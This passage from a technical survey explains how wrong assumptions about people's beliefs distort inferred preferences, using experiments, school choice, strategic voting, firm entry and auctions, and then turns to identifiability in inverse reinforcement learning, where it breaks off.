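Such errors can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment that had found that men enter tournaments more often than women, partly because they are more confident of winning. Participants who didn't see the figures behaved and answered as in the original. Among those who did, men still competed more, but the reported difference in confidence disappeared. Experimenters may do better to tell participants that honesty pays and leave out the arithmetic. At least online, they may not need a complicated rule at all. *A Horserace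 of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, compared such rules with simple unpaid questions. According to a summary of the work, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the rules' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data.

### The ultimatum game with measured beliefs

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, carried out Manski's proposal with members of a Dutch internet panel that represents the general population. They analysed 377 proposers and 335 responders in an ultimatum game over €10. Proposers chose among eight splits, none exactly equal, and responders said which of the eight they would accept. After choosing, proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer, but they were not paid for accuracy.

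Proposers' average estimates of acceptance rates differed substantially from the true rates, so assuming correct beliefs would have been a mistake. Bellemare and colleagues fitted one model of preferences using the stated beliefs and another assuming that proposers knew the true rates. They used both to predict what 260 other people gave in a dictator game, where beliefs about refusal don't matter because the recipient can't refuse. The model that assumed correct beliefs predicted that 67 per cent would give nothing and almost nobody would give €4.50, but €4.50 was the most common gift. The model that used stated beliefs predicted that €4.50 would be the most common gift, although it put too few people at €4.50 and too many at €5.50.

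This is good evidence for asking, because the dictators' choices were not used to fit either model. Asking also let Bellemare and colleagues separate the two explanations for an even split. Their estimates imply that young, highly educated men without jobs made fair offers mostly because they expected low offers to be rejected, while older, less educated men made them because they disliked inequality. An experimenter who recruited only students would have underestimated how much the Dutch dislike inequality.

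The researchers still had to correct the reports for the effect of the question's wording. They had asked some proposers how many people would accept and others how many would reject, and the first wording produced lower estimates of acceptance. To recover one belief from the two sets of answers, they assumed that the wordings biased people by equal amounts in opposite directions. They also had to allow for a link between beliefs and tastes, because proposers who expected more acceptance tended to mind less about getting the smaller share.

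### How often people act on the beliefs they report

Other experimenters have checked whether people best-respond to their own stated beliefs. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games, each with three actions per player, and state what they expected their opponents to do, with no feedback between games. On average, people failed to best-respond to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with the two thirds expected from random choice. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs lay behind the actions and the reports, even after allowing for random errors in both tasks. The reports showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions, as if people thought harder about their opponents when asked about them.

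The rate in this experiment is at the low end. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists studies with rates between 52 and 89 per cent. The highest comes from a game with only two actions, where choosing at random would give a rate of 50 per cent. But stated beliefs can be informative even when people don't always follow them. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Yaw Nyarko and Schotter in which pairs played the same game 60 times. Players best-responded to their stated beliefs 75 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as to beliefs the researchers calculated from the opponent's past moves.

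### Whether asking changes the answer

Asking a player to estimate what her opponent will do may change how she plays. Elisabet Rutström and Nathaniel Wilcox tested this in 2009 with a repeated game in which one outcome was worth 19 to the row player and every other success, for either player, was worth 1. One group was paid for the accuracy of its probability estimates under a quadratic rule, a second said only which action it expected, without payment, and a third answered no questions. Schotter and Trevino report that the paid questions changed how row players behaved and the unpaid ones made no clear difference. Column players behaved the same in all three groups.

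The effect was strongest early on. Rutström and Wilcox estimated that people who weren't asked for their beliefs needed about twenty rounds for those beliefs to become as accurate as the paid group's were from the start. Schotter and Trevino think this makes elicitation fairly harmless, because it only speeds up learning. That may be good enough for studying how experienced players behave, but a researcher who wants to explain choices in the first few rounds would be measuring beliefs that players wouldn't otherwise have had. Rutström and Wilcox also found that beliefs inferred from past moves predicted actions better than stated beliefs did, the reverse of what Nyarko and Schotter had found.

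Results from public-goods games are no clearer. In these games, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone, and many people's contributions depend on what they expect from the others. Asking about those expectations lowered contributions in one experiment, raised them in another, and made no significant difference in a third. The experiments differed in too many details to tell why their results conflict.

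Experimenters can keep questions about beliefs from influencing choices by asking them afterwards, as Bellemare and colleagues did, but then people may use their answers to justify what they have done. Andreoni and Sanchez, in *Do Beliefs Justify Actions or Do Actions Justify Beliefs?*, found signs of this in a trust game. Players who had made selfish and strategically sophisticated choices misreported their beliefs about their opponents in a way that made their own behavior look better, and a later task designed to reveal their true beliefs gave different results. This doesn't always happen. In the game studied in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (2019), people could take an opponent's money to stop the opponent from harming them, but their beliefs about the opponent's intentions were no more cynical than those of neutral observers.

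Payment can also give people a reason to misreport. Someone who earns money both for coordinating with a partner and for guessing the partner's action can insure herself by choosing one action and predicting the other. In one such experiment, about a third of people did this, compared with roughly one in six when they knew they would be paid for only one of the two tasks.

### Bad reports or bad choices?

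When someone's action doesn't fit her stated belief, the report may be a poor measure of what she believed when she acted, or she may have believed it and failed to choose the best action. Suppose that in a game with two actions, a player's choice fits her report 68 per cent of the time. At least three accounts give this figure:

| | Reports that favour the wrong action | Choices of the wrong action |
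|---|---|---|
| Her belief is steady and she reports it accurately, but she often chooses badly | 0% | 32% |
| Her belief wavers, and she reports and acts on whatever she believes at that moment | 20% | 20% |
| Her belief is steady, but she makes independent mistakes in reporting and choosing | 20% | 20% |

"Wrong" here means wrong given her steady belief, or given her average belief if it wavers. In the last two rows, the report and the choice agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

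Asking the same question repeatedly can rule out the first row. Wolff and Folli had people choose one of four boxes and gave a prize if their choice differed from that of a randomly selected earlier participant. In one version, people stated their beliefs about that participant, waited seven seconds and stated them again. Their two answers often differed, although they had learned nothing new. Wolff and Folli explain this with the account in the second row, in which people hold a range of possible beliefs and draw one each time they need it. As that account predicts, people's choices and stated beliefs disagreed more often when they were less certain.

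In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) asked 110 people five times for their beliefs about each of six versions of matching pennies, without telling them how anyone had played. In the 2025 version of the paper, they report that a large majority gave varying answers, and that variation in beliefs was as important for explaining the data as variation in choices given beliefs. They argue that learning and measurement error can't explain all the variation in stated beliefs, which would count against the third row. But their argument relies on assumptions about how reports relate to beliefs, and they accept that nobody can test directly whether a stated belief is the one that guided the action. The frequencies in the table alone can't distinguish the second row from the third.

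A third possibility, which matters more for inferring preferences, is that some apparent mistakes aren't mistakes. Researchers can only call an action a mistake if they know what the player wants. In one of Friedman and Ward's games, the first action earns a player 80 points if the opponent plays left, and the second earns 20 if the opponent plays right. Otherwise the player gets nothing. Someone who puts the chance of left at 0.3 expects 24 points from the first action and 14 from the second, but the first leaves her with nothing 70 per cent of the time. In cases like this, people chose the second action more than half the time. Friedman and Ward think people valued each extra point less than the last, even though the points were chances of winning a prize and should have been worth the same. If so, many of these choices were best responses.

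So the usual test of stated beliefs requires an observer to assume the preferences that the beliefs were meant to reveal. Some theorists respond by assuming less. Goeree and Louis (2017), in *M Equilibrium*, found that beliefs differed from person to person and didn't match actual play in any of five versions of matching pennies. In their theory, players may make mistakes and have wrong beliefs, but they choose better actions more often than worse ones, and their beliefs must rank the actions in the same order as the opponents' real behaviour would. If Dina and Omar each go in on 60 per cent of Fridays, the theory implies only that Dina's $a + 0.6b$ is above zero. That rules out $a = 2$ and $b = -4$, the case in which she wants the office to herself, but it leaves a wide range of other preferences.

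An observer can get the preferences wrong even when the reported beliefs fit the choices perfectly. Suppose Dina's true values are $a = -2$ and $b = 4$, and she reports every belief as halfway between what she actually believes and 50 per cent, so that 40 per cent becomes 45 and 60 becomes 55. An observer who trusts her reports will explain all her choices with $a = -4$ and $b = 8$, and conclude that she cares twice as much about Omar's company as she does. Offering her more bonuses wouldn't expose the error, because these values would fit her choices at every bonus.

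The observer could try to correct for this by asking Dina to report some known probabilities, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn, and measuring how far her answers are from the true values. Schotter and Trevino describe experiments that use this calibration. It works if she distorts her beliefs about Omar in the same way as she distorts the odds for the urn, which the observer has to assume.

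## How far do wrong assumptions about beliefs change conclusions from real data?

Outside the laboratory, a wrong assumption about beliefs can make no difference, or it can reverse a researcher's advice to a government. The clearest reversal comes from New Haven, Connecticut, where families rank up to four high schools when they apply.

### Choosing a high school

Until 2016, New Haven assigned school places using a close variant of the Boston mechanism, which gives priority at each school to the students who ranked it highest and uses a lottery to choose among students with the same priority. A popular school may have no places left for students who listed it second, so a family can do better by putting a less popular school first. Under the main alternative, deferred acceptance, listing a school lower doesn't reduce a student's priority there, so families can safely list schools in their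 true order.

One advantage of the Boston mechanism is that places tend to go to the families who want them most. Families who care a great deal about their favourite school will risk listing it first, while others will list a safer choice. But this works only if families know their chances of admission.

*Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, 2020) reports interviews with 417 households about their favourite schools and their chances of admission under various hypothetical applications. Their estimates of these chances were off by 37 percentage points on average. Families were about 12 points too pessimistic about schools listed first and 30 points too optimistic about schools listed second. Only 21 per cent knew that listing a school second could lower a student's chances there, less than the third expected from random guessing among the three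 possible answers.

Many families tried to be strategic anyway. Of those who applied, 32 per cent put a school other than their favourite first, and in almost half of these cases the favourite would have been easier to get into than the school they put first. The lists were therefore a poor guide to what families wanted. One school, Engineering and Science, was the favourite of 10.5 per cent of students but came first on 21.6 per cent of applications.

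An invented example shows how a mistake about chances can distort inferred preferences. A mother values her favourite school at 10, her second choice at 8 and the neighbourhood school at 0. Listed first, the favourite offers her child a 30 per cent chance and the second choice a 90 per cent chance. Listed second, neither has any places left. She wrongly thinks that the order makes no difference to the chances, so she compares

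$$\text{favourite first: } 0.3\times 10 + 0.7\times 0.9\times 8 = 8.04$$

$$\text{second choice first: } 0.9\times 8 + 0.1\times 0.3\times 10 = 7.5$$

and lists her favourite first. In fact this list is worth only 3 to her, and the other is worth 7.2. An observer who assumes that she knows the true chances will conclude that she values her favourite at 24 or more, since otherwise she would have played safe. The observer will also think that the Boston mechanism is serving her well, by letting her show how much she wants that school.

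Kapor and colleagues estimated families' preferences twice. For one estimate, they assumed that each family chose the best application given its own beliefs, and they used the survey answers to determine how large the errors in those beliefs were likely to be, including for families who weren't interviewed. For the other, they ignored the survey and assumed that every family knew its chances of admission. They measured welfare in miles of travel, so a gain of 1 is as good for a family as having its school a mile closer.

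With the survey, Kapor and colleagues estimated that switching to deferred acceptance would make families better off by 3.9 miles on average. Without it, they estimated that the switch would make families worse off by 1.8 miles. The sizes depend heavily on the model. When they left out the cost of taking part and the decision whether to accept a place, the estimates shrank to a gain of 0.9 miles with the survey and a loss of 0.2 miles without it, so omitting the survey still reversed the conclusion.

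If every family knew its true chances, New Haven's existing system would be better in both versions, by about half a mile in the version with the survey. So the assumption of correct beliefs led to the wrong recommendation mainly because families didn't know their true chances. Teaching families those chances would be an alternative to changing the system, but the simulations suggest that it would have to remove nearly all their errors to do as well.

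The survey has weaknesses. Families were interviewed after they had learned where their children would go, and they weren't paid for accurate answers. Only 72 per cent of applicants correctly remembered which school they had put first, though leaving out the rest barely changed the results. Reassuringly, stated beliefs predicted whether a family listed its favourite school first, and the true chances of admission added nothing to the prediction once stated beliefs were included. But the model assumes that families' errors are unrelated to their tastes, which would be wrong if parents investigated their favourite schools more carefully.

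### Voting for a second choice

Similarly, a voter whose favourite candidate has no chance may vote for her second choice to keep out the candidate she likes least. Kawai and Watanabe (2013) studied this in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, using the single-member districts in Japan's 2005 general election.

They assumed that some voters are sincere and always vote for their favourite. The others are strategic and consider only the cases in which one vote could matter, when two candidates are tied for first place or one vote apart. Let $T_{kl}$ be the relative probability that a voter gives to such a close result between candidates $k$ and $l$, and $u_k$ her utility if $k$ wins. A strategic voter chooses the candidate $k$ with the highest value of

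$$\sum_l T_{kl}\,(u_k - u_l)$$

Suppose a strategic voter's utilities are 10 for the liberal, 6 for the centrist and 0 for the conservative. The table gives her beliefs in two districts and the value of each vote.

| | Liberal and centrist close | Liberal and conservative close | Centrist and conservative close | Value of voting liberal | Value of voting centrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The liberal is far behind | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
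| The liberal is a front-runner | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 8.2 | 0.7 |

She is strategic in both districts, but she abandons her favourite only in the first. Kawai and Watanabe call a vote for anyone but the voter's favourite a misaligned vote. They estimated that 63.4 to 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of votes were misaligned. The ranges differ so much because most strategic voters had no reason to abandon their favourite. Earlier researchers had measured misaligned voting, by comparing people's votes with their preferences, but reported it as strategic voting.

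The estimates are ranges because Kawai and Watanabe assumed little about beliefs. A working-paper version, Kawai and Watanabe (2010), explains that they avoided the standard equilibrium model because, with three candidates, it implies either that the second and third get exactly the same number of votes or that voters think only the top two could be in a close race. They required only that voters in a district share the same beliefs and think close results at least as likely for candidates with more votes as for those with fewer. They note that replacing equilibrium with rationalizability would have restricted the data about as much.

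This leaves some uncertainty about preferences too. Suppose a party's vote share is five percentage points higher in towns with more old people. If strategic voters think the party can't win, only sincere voters support it, so age must strongly affect their preferences to produce the difference. If the party is a serious contender, strategic voters who like it also vote for it, and a weaker effect of age would produce the same difference.

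To estimate how many voters were strategic, Kawai and Watanabe compared similar towns in different districts. If everyone votes sincerely, a liberal town in a liberal district and one in a conservative district should vote alike. If many voters are strategic, the town in the conservative district may favour the centrist. The comparison depends on accounting for other differences between the towns. If living among conservatives makes people more conservative, the method could misclassify a change in tastes as strategic voting.

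Even a few misaligned votes can change who wins a seat. The 2010 version estimated that 2.4 to 5.5 per cent of votes were misaligned, and simulated the results in 175 districts if everybody had voted sincerely. The Liberal Democratic Party would have lost between 20 and 45 of its 131 seats in these districts, and the Democratic Party of Japan would have added between 17 and 40 to its 35. An observer who assumed that everybody voted for their favourite would therefore have misjudged which party many districts preferred, even though the assumption was correct for at least 94 per cent of voters.

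Spenkuch (2012), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, found that almost a third of German voters abandon their favourite candidate if she is out of contention. This figure is much higher than the Japanese one partly because it leaves out everyone whose favourite could win. It is more useful for predicting what supporters of a small party will do, while the Japanese figure is better for estimating how far a whole election result departs from people's preferences.

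### Opening a restaurant

A restaurant chain deciding whether to open in a town has to predict whether its rival will open there too. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) studies such decisions by McDonald's and Burger King as they expanded in the early years of the UK fast-food industry.

McDonald's took account of how many restaurants Burger King already had in an area. Burger King was less likely to open a restaurant where it already had many, but the number of McDonald's restaurants there made almost no difference to its decision. This is hard to explain if the two chains compete for the same customers and Burger King correctly predicts what McDonald's will do. An observer who assumes correct beliefs may conclude that McDonald's did little harm to Burger King's business.

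Aguirregabiria and Magesan relied on an exclusion restriction, like the bonus that changed Omar's payoffs but not Dina's. They assumed that the restaurants a rival had last year don't directly affect a chain's profit this year. Those restaurants do affect the rival's own costs, because it has already paid to set up in those places and can supply nearby restaurants more cheaply. So they affect what the chain should expect the rival to do.

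As with Omar's bonus, this let them test whether beliefs were correct. They used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well a model fits with and without a restriction, and found significant evidence that beliefs were biased.

To also estimate the chains' beliefs and profits, Aguirregabiria and Magesan assumed that a chain predicts its rival correctly in areas close to the rival's existing restaurants. They allowed beliefs to be wrong in any way in more distant areas, which the rival had not yet explored. Under these assumptions, they found that an analyst who required correct beliefs everywhere would substantially underestimate the effect of competition on profit.

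This can happen when a firm expects its rival's behaviour to vary less from place to place than it actually does. Suppose the rival opens in 20 per cent of towns of one kind and 80 per cent of towns of another, but the firm expects 40 and 60 per cent. In the second kind of town, the firm acts as if its expected profit were lower by 0.5 units.

| Assumption about the firm's beliefs | Change in the expected chance of a rival | Estimated loss of profit from a rival |
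|---|---|---|
| They are correct | 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 |
| They are 40 and 60 per cent | 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |

The firm barely reacts because it doesn't see how different the towns are, but the first observer takes this to mean that it doesn't mind competition. The method described earlier for restaurant chains with different numbers of outlets gave a similar result for the opening hours of McDonald's and KFC in China. Assuming equilibrium would have understated the effect of each chain's hours on the other by more than half.

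Aguirregabiria argues that firms with less accurate beliefs about their rivals can survive competition from firms with more accurate ones, just as firms with different productivity survive in the same industry, even though all firms have strong reasons to predict their rivals well. He expects biased beliefs mainly in new markets and after changes in regulation, and lists studies that found them in American telecommunications after deregulation, in the British and Texan electricity markets, and in liquor sales in Washington State.

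Experience should help firms form correct beliefs, though how much depends on how they learn. Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018), in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*, compare several models of learning. A firm that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability will usually reach the right ones if it initially considered them possible. If a firm instead always gives the latest observation the same weight, it generally won't settle on the right beliefs because it keeps overreacting to recent events, but it may adjust faster when the market changes.

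### Bidding in an auction

Economists also use bids to work out how much bidders value an object. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A bidder offers less than the object is worth to her, because otherwise she would gain nothing by winning. How much less depends on what she expects the others to bid.

Suppose there are $n$ bidders whose values are private and unrelated to one another. Let $G(b)$ be the probability that any one rival bids less than $b$, and $g(b)$ the corresponding density, roughly the probability that the rival's bid falls within a pound of width around $b$. A bidder with value $v$ who cares only about her average profit chooses $b$ to maximise

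$$(v-b)\,G(b)^{n-1}$$

Raising the bid slightly makes her more likely to win but reduces her profit if she does. At the best bid these effects cancel out, which gives

$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)}$$

Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong showed in 2000 how to use this formula. If beliefs are correct, $G$ and $g$ describe the bids people actually make, so an economist can estimate both from past auctions and convert each bid into a value without assuming anything about how values are distributed.

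Suppose two people bid for a painting, and one of them bids £25. In past auctions of this kind, 82 per cent of bids were below £25, and about 2.5 per cent fell within each pound around it. The formula gives her value as

$$25 + \frac{0.82}{0.025} = 57.8$$

or about £58. But if her beliefs are wrong, the economist should use the distribution she expects, not the real one. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri worked out in 2007 how level-k bidders would behave in auctions. They considered two kinds of level-0 bidder, one who bids at random and another who bids exactly what the object is worth to her.

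Suppose each bidder knows that her rival's value is the smaller of two random draws between £0 and £100. Equilibrium bidding would then produce the past bids described above. A level-1 bidder who expects a random bid between £0 and £100 would bid half her value, and a level-2 bidder would expect her rival to bid like a level-1 bidder.

| What she thinks her rival does | Chance that the rival bids below £25 | Chance per pound around £25 | Her value if she bids £25 |
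|---|---|---|---|
| Bids as in equilibrium | 0.82 | 0.025 | £58 |
| Bids at random (level 1) | 0.25 | 0.010 | £50 |
| Bids her full value (level 1) | 0.44 | 0.015 | £54 |
| Bids half her value (level 2) | 0.75 | 0.020 | £62.50 |

The same bid would earn her a profit of anywhere from £25 to £37.50 if she won. An economist would have to decide which row describes the buyers before working out how much they gain from these auctions or where to set a minimum price.

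The differences depend on how values are distributed. If each bidder's value were equally likely to be anything between £0 and £100, all four beliefs would imply a value of £50 for a bid of £25, because a bidder with any of them would bid half her value. An experiment with such values therefore can't distinguish equilibrium from these level-k beliefs, but an economist who chose the wrong one would still infer the right values. Crawford and Iriberri used level-k beliefs to explain why people bid more than equilibrium predicts in some experiments where values weren't evenly distributed. In the table, for example, the bidder who expects a random rival bids £25 with a value of £50, but in equilibrium she would bid about £22.

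### Which conclusions were most sensitive

The assumption of correct beliefs distorted conclusions most in New Haven because the question was whether to keep a system in which families do worse if they guess wrong. Assuming that families guess correctly rules out that system's main drawback. It seems especially risky to compare rules that require people to predict each other with rules that don't without evidence about beliefs.

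Estimates of how strongly people or firms care about something were also sensitive to assumptions about beliefs. For the fast-food chains, the assumption made a real effect look smaller but didn't change its direction. The Japanese votes were the least misleading about individual preferences, but seats depended on narrow margins, so small errors about voters could still add up to large errors about the makeup of parliament.

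## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover from an agent assumed to be rational?

An agent who acts repeatedly may choose an action because she likes it for its own sake or because she likes what it leads to. Inverse reinforcement learning has to separate these reasons but often can't, even with unlimited data from a perfectly rational agent who knows how her surroundings work. If the agent is wrong about what others will do, the learner can also mistake her false beliefs for preferences.

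Any policy is optimal under many different reward functions, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This rule of thumb doesn't guarantee that the chosen function matches what the agent wants.

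Economists had run into the same difficulty. John Rust showed in 1994 that models of repeated choice are generally not identified. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed that an economist has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks, and the agent's present and future utility from one reference action before the data can determine the utilities of the other actions. An economist who fixes these things differently will find different utilities that fit the data just as well.

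### Counting the unknowns

Suppose there are $S$ states and $A$ actions. The reward function has a number for each state and action, or $SA$ numbers. For each state and action, the agent also has beliefs about which of the $S$ states comes next. These probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, which leaves $SA(S-1)$ numbers. With the discount factor, the total is

$$1 + SA + SA(S-1) = 1 + S^2A$$

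A policy supplies far fewer numbers than there are unknowns. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so with $S$ states and $A$ actions the observer learns $S(A-1)$ independent numbers. With two states and two actions, there are 9 unknowns and 2 observed numbers. With ten states and five actions, there are 501 unknowns and 40 observed numbers.

Most researchers reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that they know the discount factor and that the agent's beliefs about transitions are correct, which lets them estimate those beliefs from observed transitions. Only the $SA$ rewards are then unknown. The policy gives only $SA - S$ numbers, so one number per state remains free.

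### Different rewards with the same policy

Vera drives to work on a motorway with a slow lane and a fast lane. Each minute she either stays in her lane or changes to the other. Her discount factor is 0.9, and she has logit taste shocks like Dina's. When she is in the slow lane she pulls out 80 per cent of the time, and when she is in the fast lane she stays there 90 per cent of the time. All three of these reward functions fit her driving, with the numbers rounded:

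| | Stay in slow lane | Pull out | Stay in fast lane | Move back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the fast lane and finds changing lanes a nuisance | 0 | −0.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| She enjoys pulling out | 0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| She likes staying in either lane equally, but loves pulling out and hates moving back | 0 | 14.9 | 0 | −15.7 |

The second and third rows come from the first by a transformation called reward shaping. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace $r$ with

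$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta E[h(s')] - h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $E$ averages over the transition probabilities. Setting $h$ to 0 for the slow lane and 2 for the fast lane gives the second row. Setting it to 0 and 17 gives the third.

Shaping works like a loan. In the second row, Vera receives an extra 1.8 for pulling out, which is 0.9 times 2. She then pays 0.2 for every minute she stays in the fast lane and 2 when she leaves it. Whenever she leaves, the payments exactly cancel what she received, once each is discounted to the minute when she pulled out. The same holds for any $h$, because

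$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\left[\beta h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\right] = -h(s_0)$$

The first term in each period cancels the second term in the next, leaving only the term for the starting state. Vera can't change where she started, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The argument also holds with taste shocks.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced shaping in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, as a safe way for a designer to change a machine's rewards. Shaping also limits what an observer can learn about an agent's rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that when an agent follows the logit formula and the transitions don't change, the reward functions that fit her policy are exactly those that shaping can produce from her true one. (They derive the formula from an agent who values some randomness in her own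 choices, while economists derive it from taste shocks.) If an agent always takes the best action, even more reward functions fit, because the observer learns which action is best but not by how much.

The rewards in the second row are the logarithms of Vera's choice probabilities, plus a constant. An agent with these rewards never has to think ahead, because her future is worth the same whatever she does. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always explain a policy this way, and Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with showing that any model of a forward-looking agent is observationally equivalent to one in which the agent ignores the future. Cao and colleagues think many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume such an agent.

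### When the road changes

Now suppose Vera takes a road where the fast lane merges back into the slow lane after only a minute. She can pull out again when the next stretch of fast lane begins. If she knows this, the first reward function implies that she will pull out 65 per cent of the time, the second 80 per cent and the third nearly always.

The rewards disagree because shaping used the old road's transitions. On the new road, the Vera in the second row still receives 1.8 for pulling out, but the merge then returns her to the slow lane with a penalty of 0.2 instead of the old 2, so she keeps most of the 1.8.

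A designer can avoid this by adding $\beta h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. The added rewards then cancel on any road. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes this as the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policies under all transitions, and shows that this remains true even when the designer knows certain things about the transitions. But if an observer infers a reward for each state and action, that reward already averages over the old road's transitions.

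Some predictions don't depend on which reward function is correct. If the motorway company charged Vera 1 unit each time she pulled out, all three reward functions would lead to the prediction that she'd do it 77 per cent of the time. The toll adds the same known amount to each reward function and doesn't change the transitions, so the three still differ only by shaping. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found some predictions that depend on the choice of reward function and some that don't, both in a model of a monopolist deciding whether to enter a market and in a model of how farmers use land. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that researchers can't detect from different kinds of data, so that they can check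 whether the ambiguity matters for their purposes.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually solve this with an anchor action, whose reward the observer already knows in every state. These rewards supply the $S$ missing numbers. If the observer knows that staying put is worth 0 to Vera in the slow lane and 1.7 in the fast lane, only the first row of the table fits.

A wrong anchor is hard to notice. An observer who assumed that staying in either lane was worth 0 would end up with the third row, which fits Vera's driving perfectly, and would expect her to pull out at every opportunity on the new road.

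Sometimes an anchor is easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader can always stop, and the researchers assumed that stopping has zero value and no later consequences. They used readers' decisions to continue or stop to work out how much readers valued each episode. They concluded that publishers would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and giving away the weaker ones. The model was also fitted to only the control group in a field experiment, and it predicted how readers in the experiment would respond. That is better evidence for an anchor than a good fit to the original data.

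Computer scientists more often restrict the form of the reward function. Justin Fu and colleagues proved in 2018 that their method recovers the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state and each action has only one possible result. They trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A robot trained to imitate the original gait failed completely, but one trained on the inferred reward learned to crawl. Each action has only one possible result on Vera's roads, but her reward doesn't depend only on the state. She cares which lane she is in and also minds changing lanes, so no reward function that depends only on the lane fits her driving.

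Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents whose rewards may change over time, which adds free parameters at every step. They give a fast algorithm for finding a reward function that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes. They also look for reward functions that use as few features as possible. These methods help when the agent's preferences are stable or simple, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that they are.

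### Watching the agent in two environments

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can do without an anchor by watching an agent in two environments that differ enough. Vera's two roads do. Any reward function that fits her driving on both must be a shaped version of her true one on each road, using some function $h$ on the first and some function $k$ on the second. The two shaped versions have to be equal for every lane and action:

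| | Change in reward from shaping, first road | Change in reward from shaping, second road |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in slow lane | $-0.1\,h(\text{slow})$ | $-0.1\,k(\text{slow})$ |
| Pull out | $0.9\,h(\text{fast}) - h(\text{slow})$ | $0.9\,k(\text{fast}) - k(\text{slow})$ |
| Stay in fast lane | $-0.1\,h(\text{fast})$ | $0.9\,k(\text{slow}) - k(\text{fast})$ |

The first line makes $h$ and $k$ equal for the slow lane, and the second then makes them equal for the fast lane. Given these equalities, the third line requires $h(\text{fast}) = h(\text{slow})$. Moving back adds no further constraint. So $h$ is a constant that adds the same amount to every reward, which doesn't affect any choice.

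The same reasoning shows when a second environment doesn't help. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the reward stays ambiguous if some shaping in one environment and some shaping in the other produce the same new reward function. For example, if Vera's actions didn't affect which lane she was in next, observing her on a hundred roads would show only how she compares the two actions within each lane.

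Changing the agent's patience can work as well as changing her surroundings, because an agent who discounts the future more heavily gives more weight to the immediate reward. A known deadline can have a similar effect if the reward function stays the same, since the future matters less as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour up to a deadline is enough.

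These results assume that the observer knows the two policies exactly. When the environments are nearly the same, small errors in the observed frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour that bounds the error in terms of how much the transitions differ.

The method also relies on the assumption that changing the environment doesn't change the agent's rewards, which is much like the exclusion restriction behind Omar's bonus. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the data as coming from two experts who want the same thing in different surroundings, but two real people may want different things.

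The observer must also know what the agent believes about both environments. Suppose Vera doesn't realise that the fast lane on the second road is about to end, and drives exactly as she does on the first, pulling out 80 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes she knows will look for a reward function that gives this policy on both roads. The one in the second row of the first table fits, because an agent with those rewards ignores the future and so behaves the same everywhere. By the theorem, it is the only reward function that fits, up to an added constant. Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the observer will therefore conclude that Vera enjoys pulling out, when she actually finds it a nuisance and is hoping for a long run in the fast lane.

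### Other drivers as part of the environment

People are most likely to misjudge transitions that depend on someone else. Arora and Doshi (2021) use the example of joining a freeway from an entry ramp. Recorded trips might show how a typical driver on the ramp weighs safety against speed. Most methods treat everything outside the observed driver as her environment, so the other cars' behavior becomes part of the transition probabilities.

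Let $b$ be what the other driver does, $B(b|s)$ the probability that the observed driver assigns to it, and $T(s'|s,a,b)$ the chance that their two actions together lead to $s'$. The transition probabilities she acts on are

$$\hat p(s'|s,a) = \sum_b B(b|s)\,T(s'|s,a,b)$$

She may know $T$, which describes how cars move, but still have the wrong $\hat p$ because she is wrong about the other driver.

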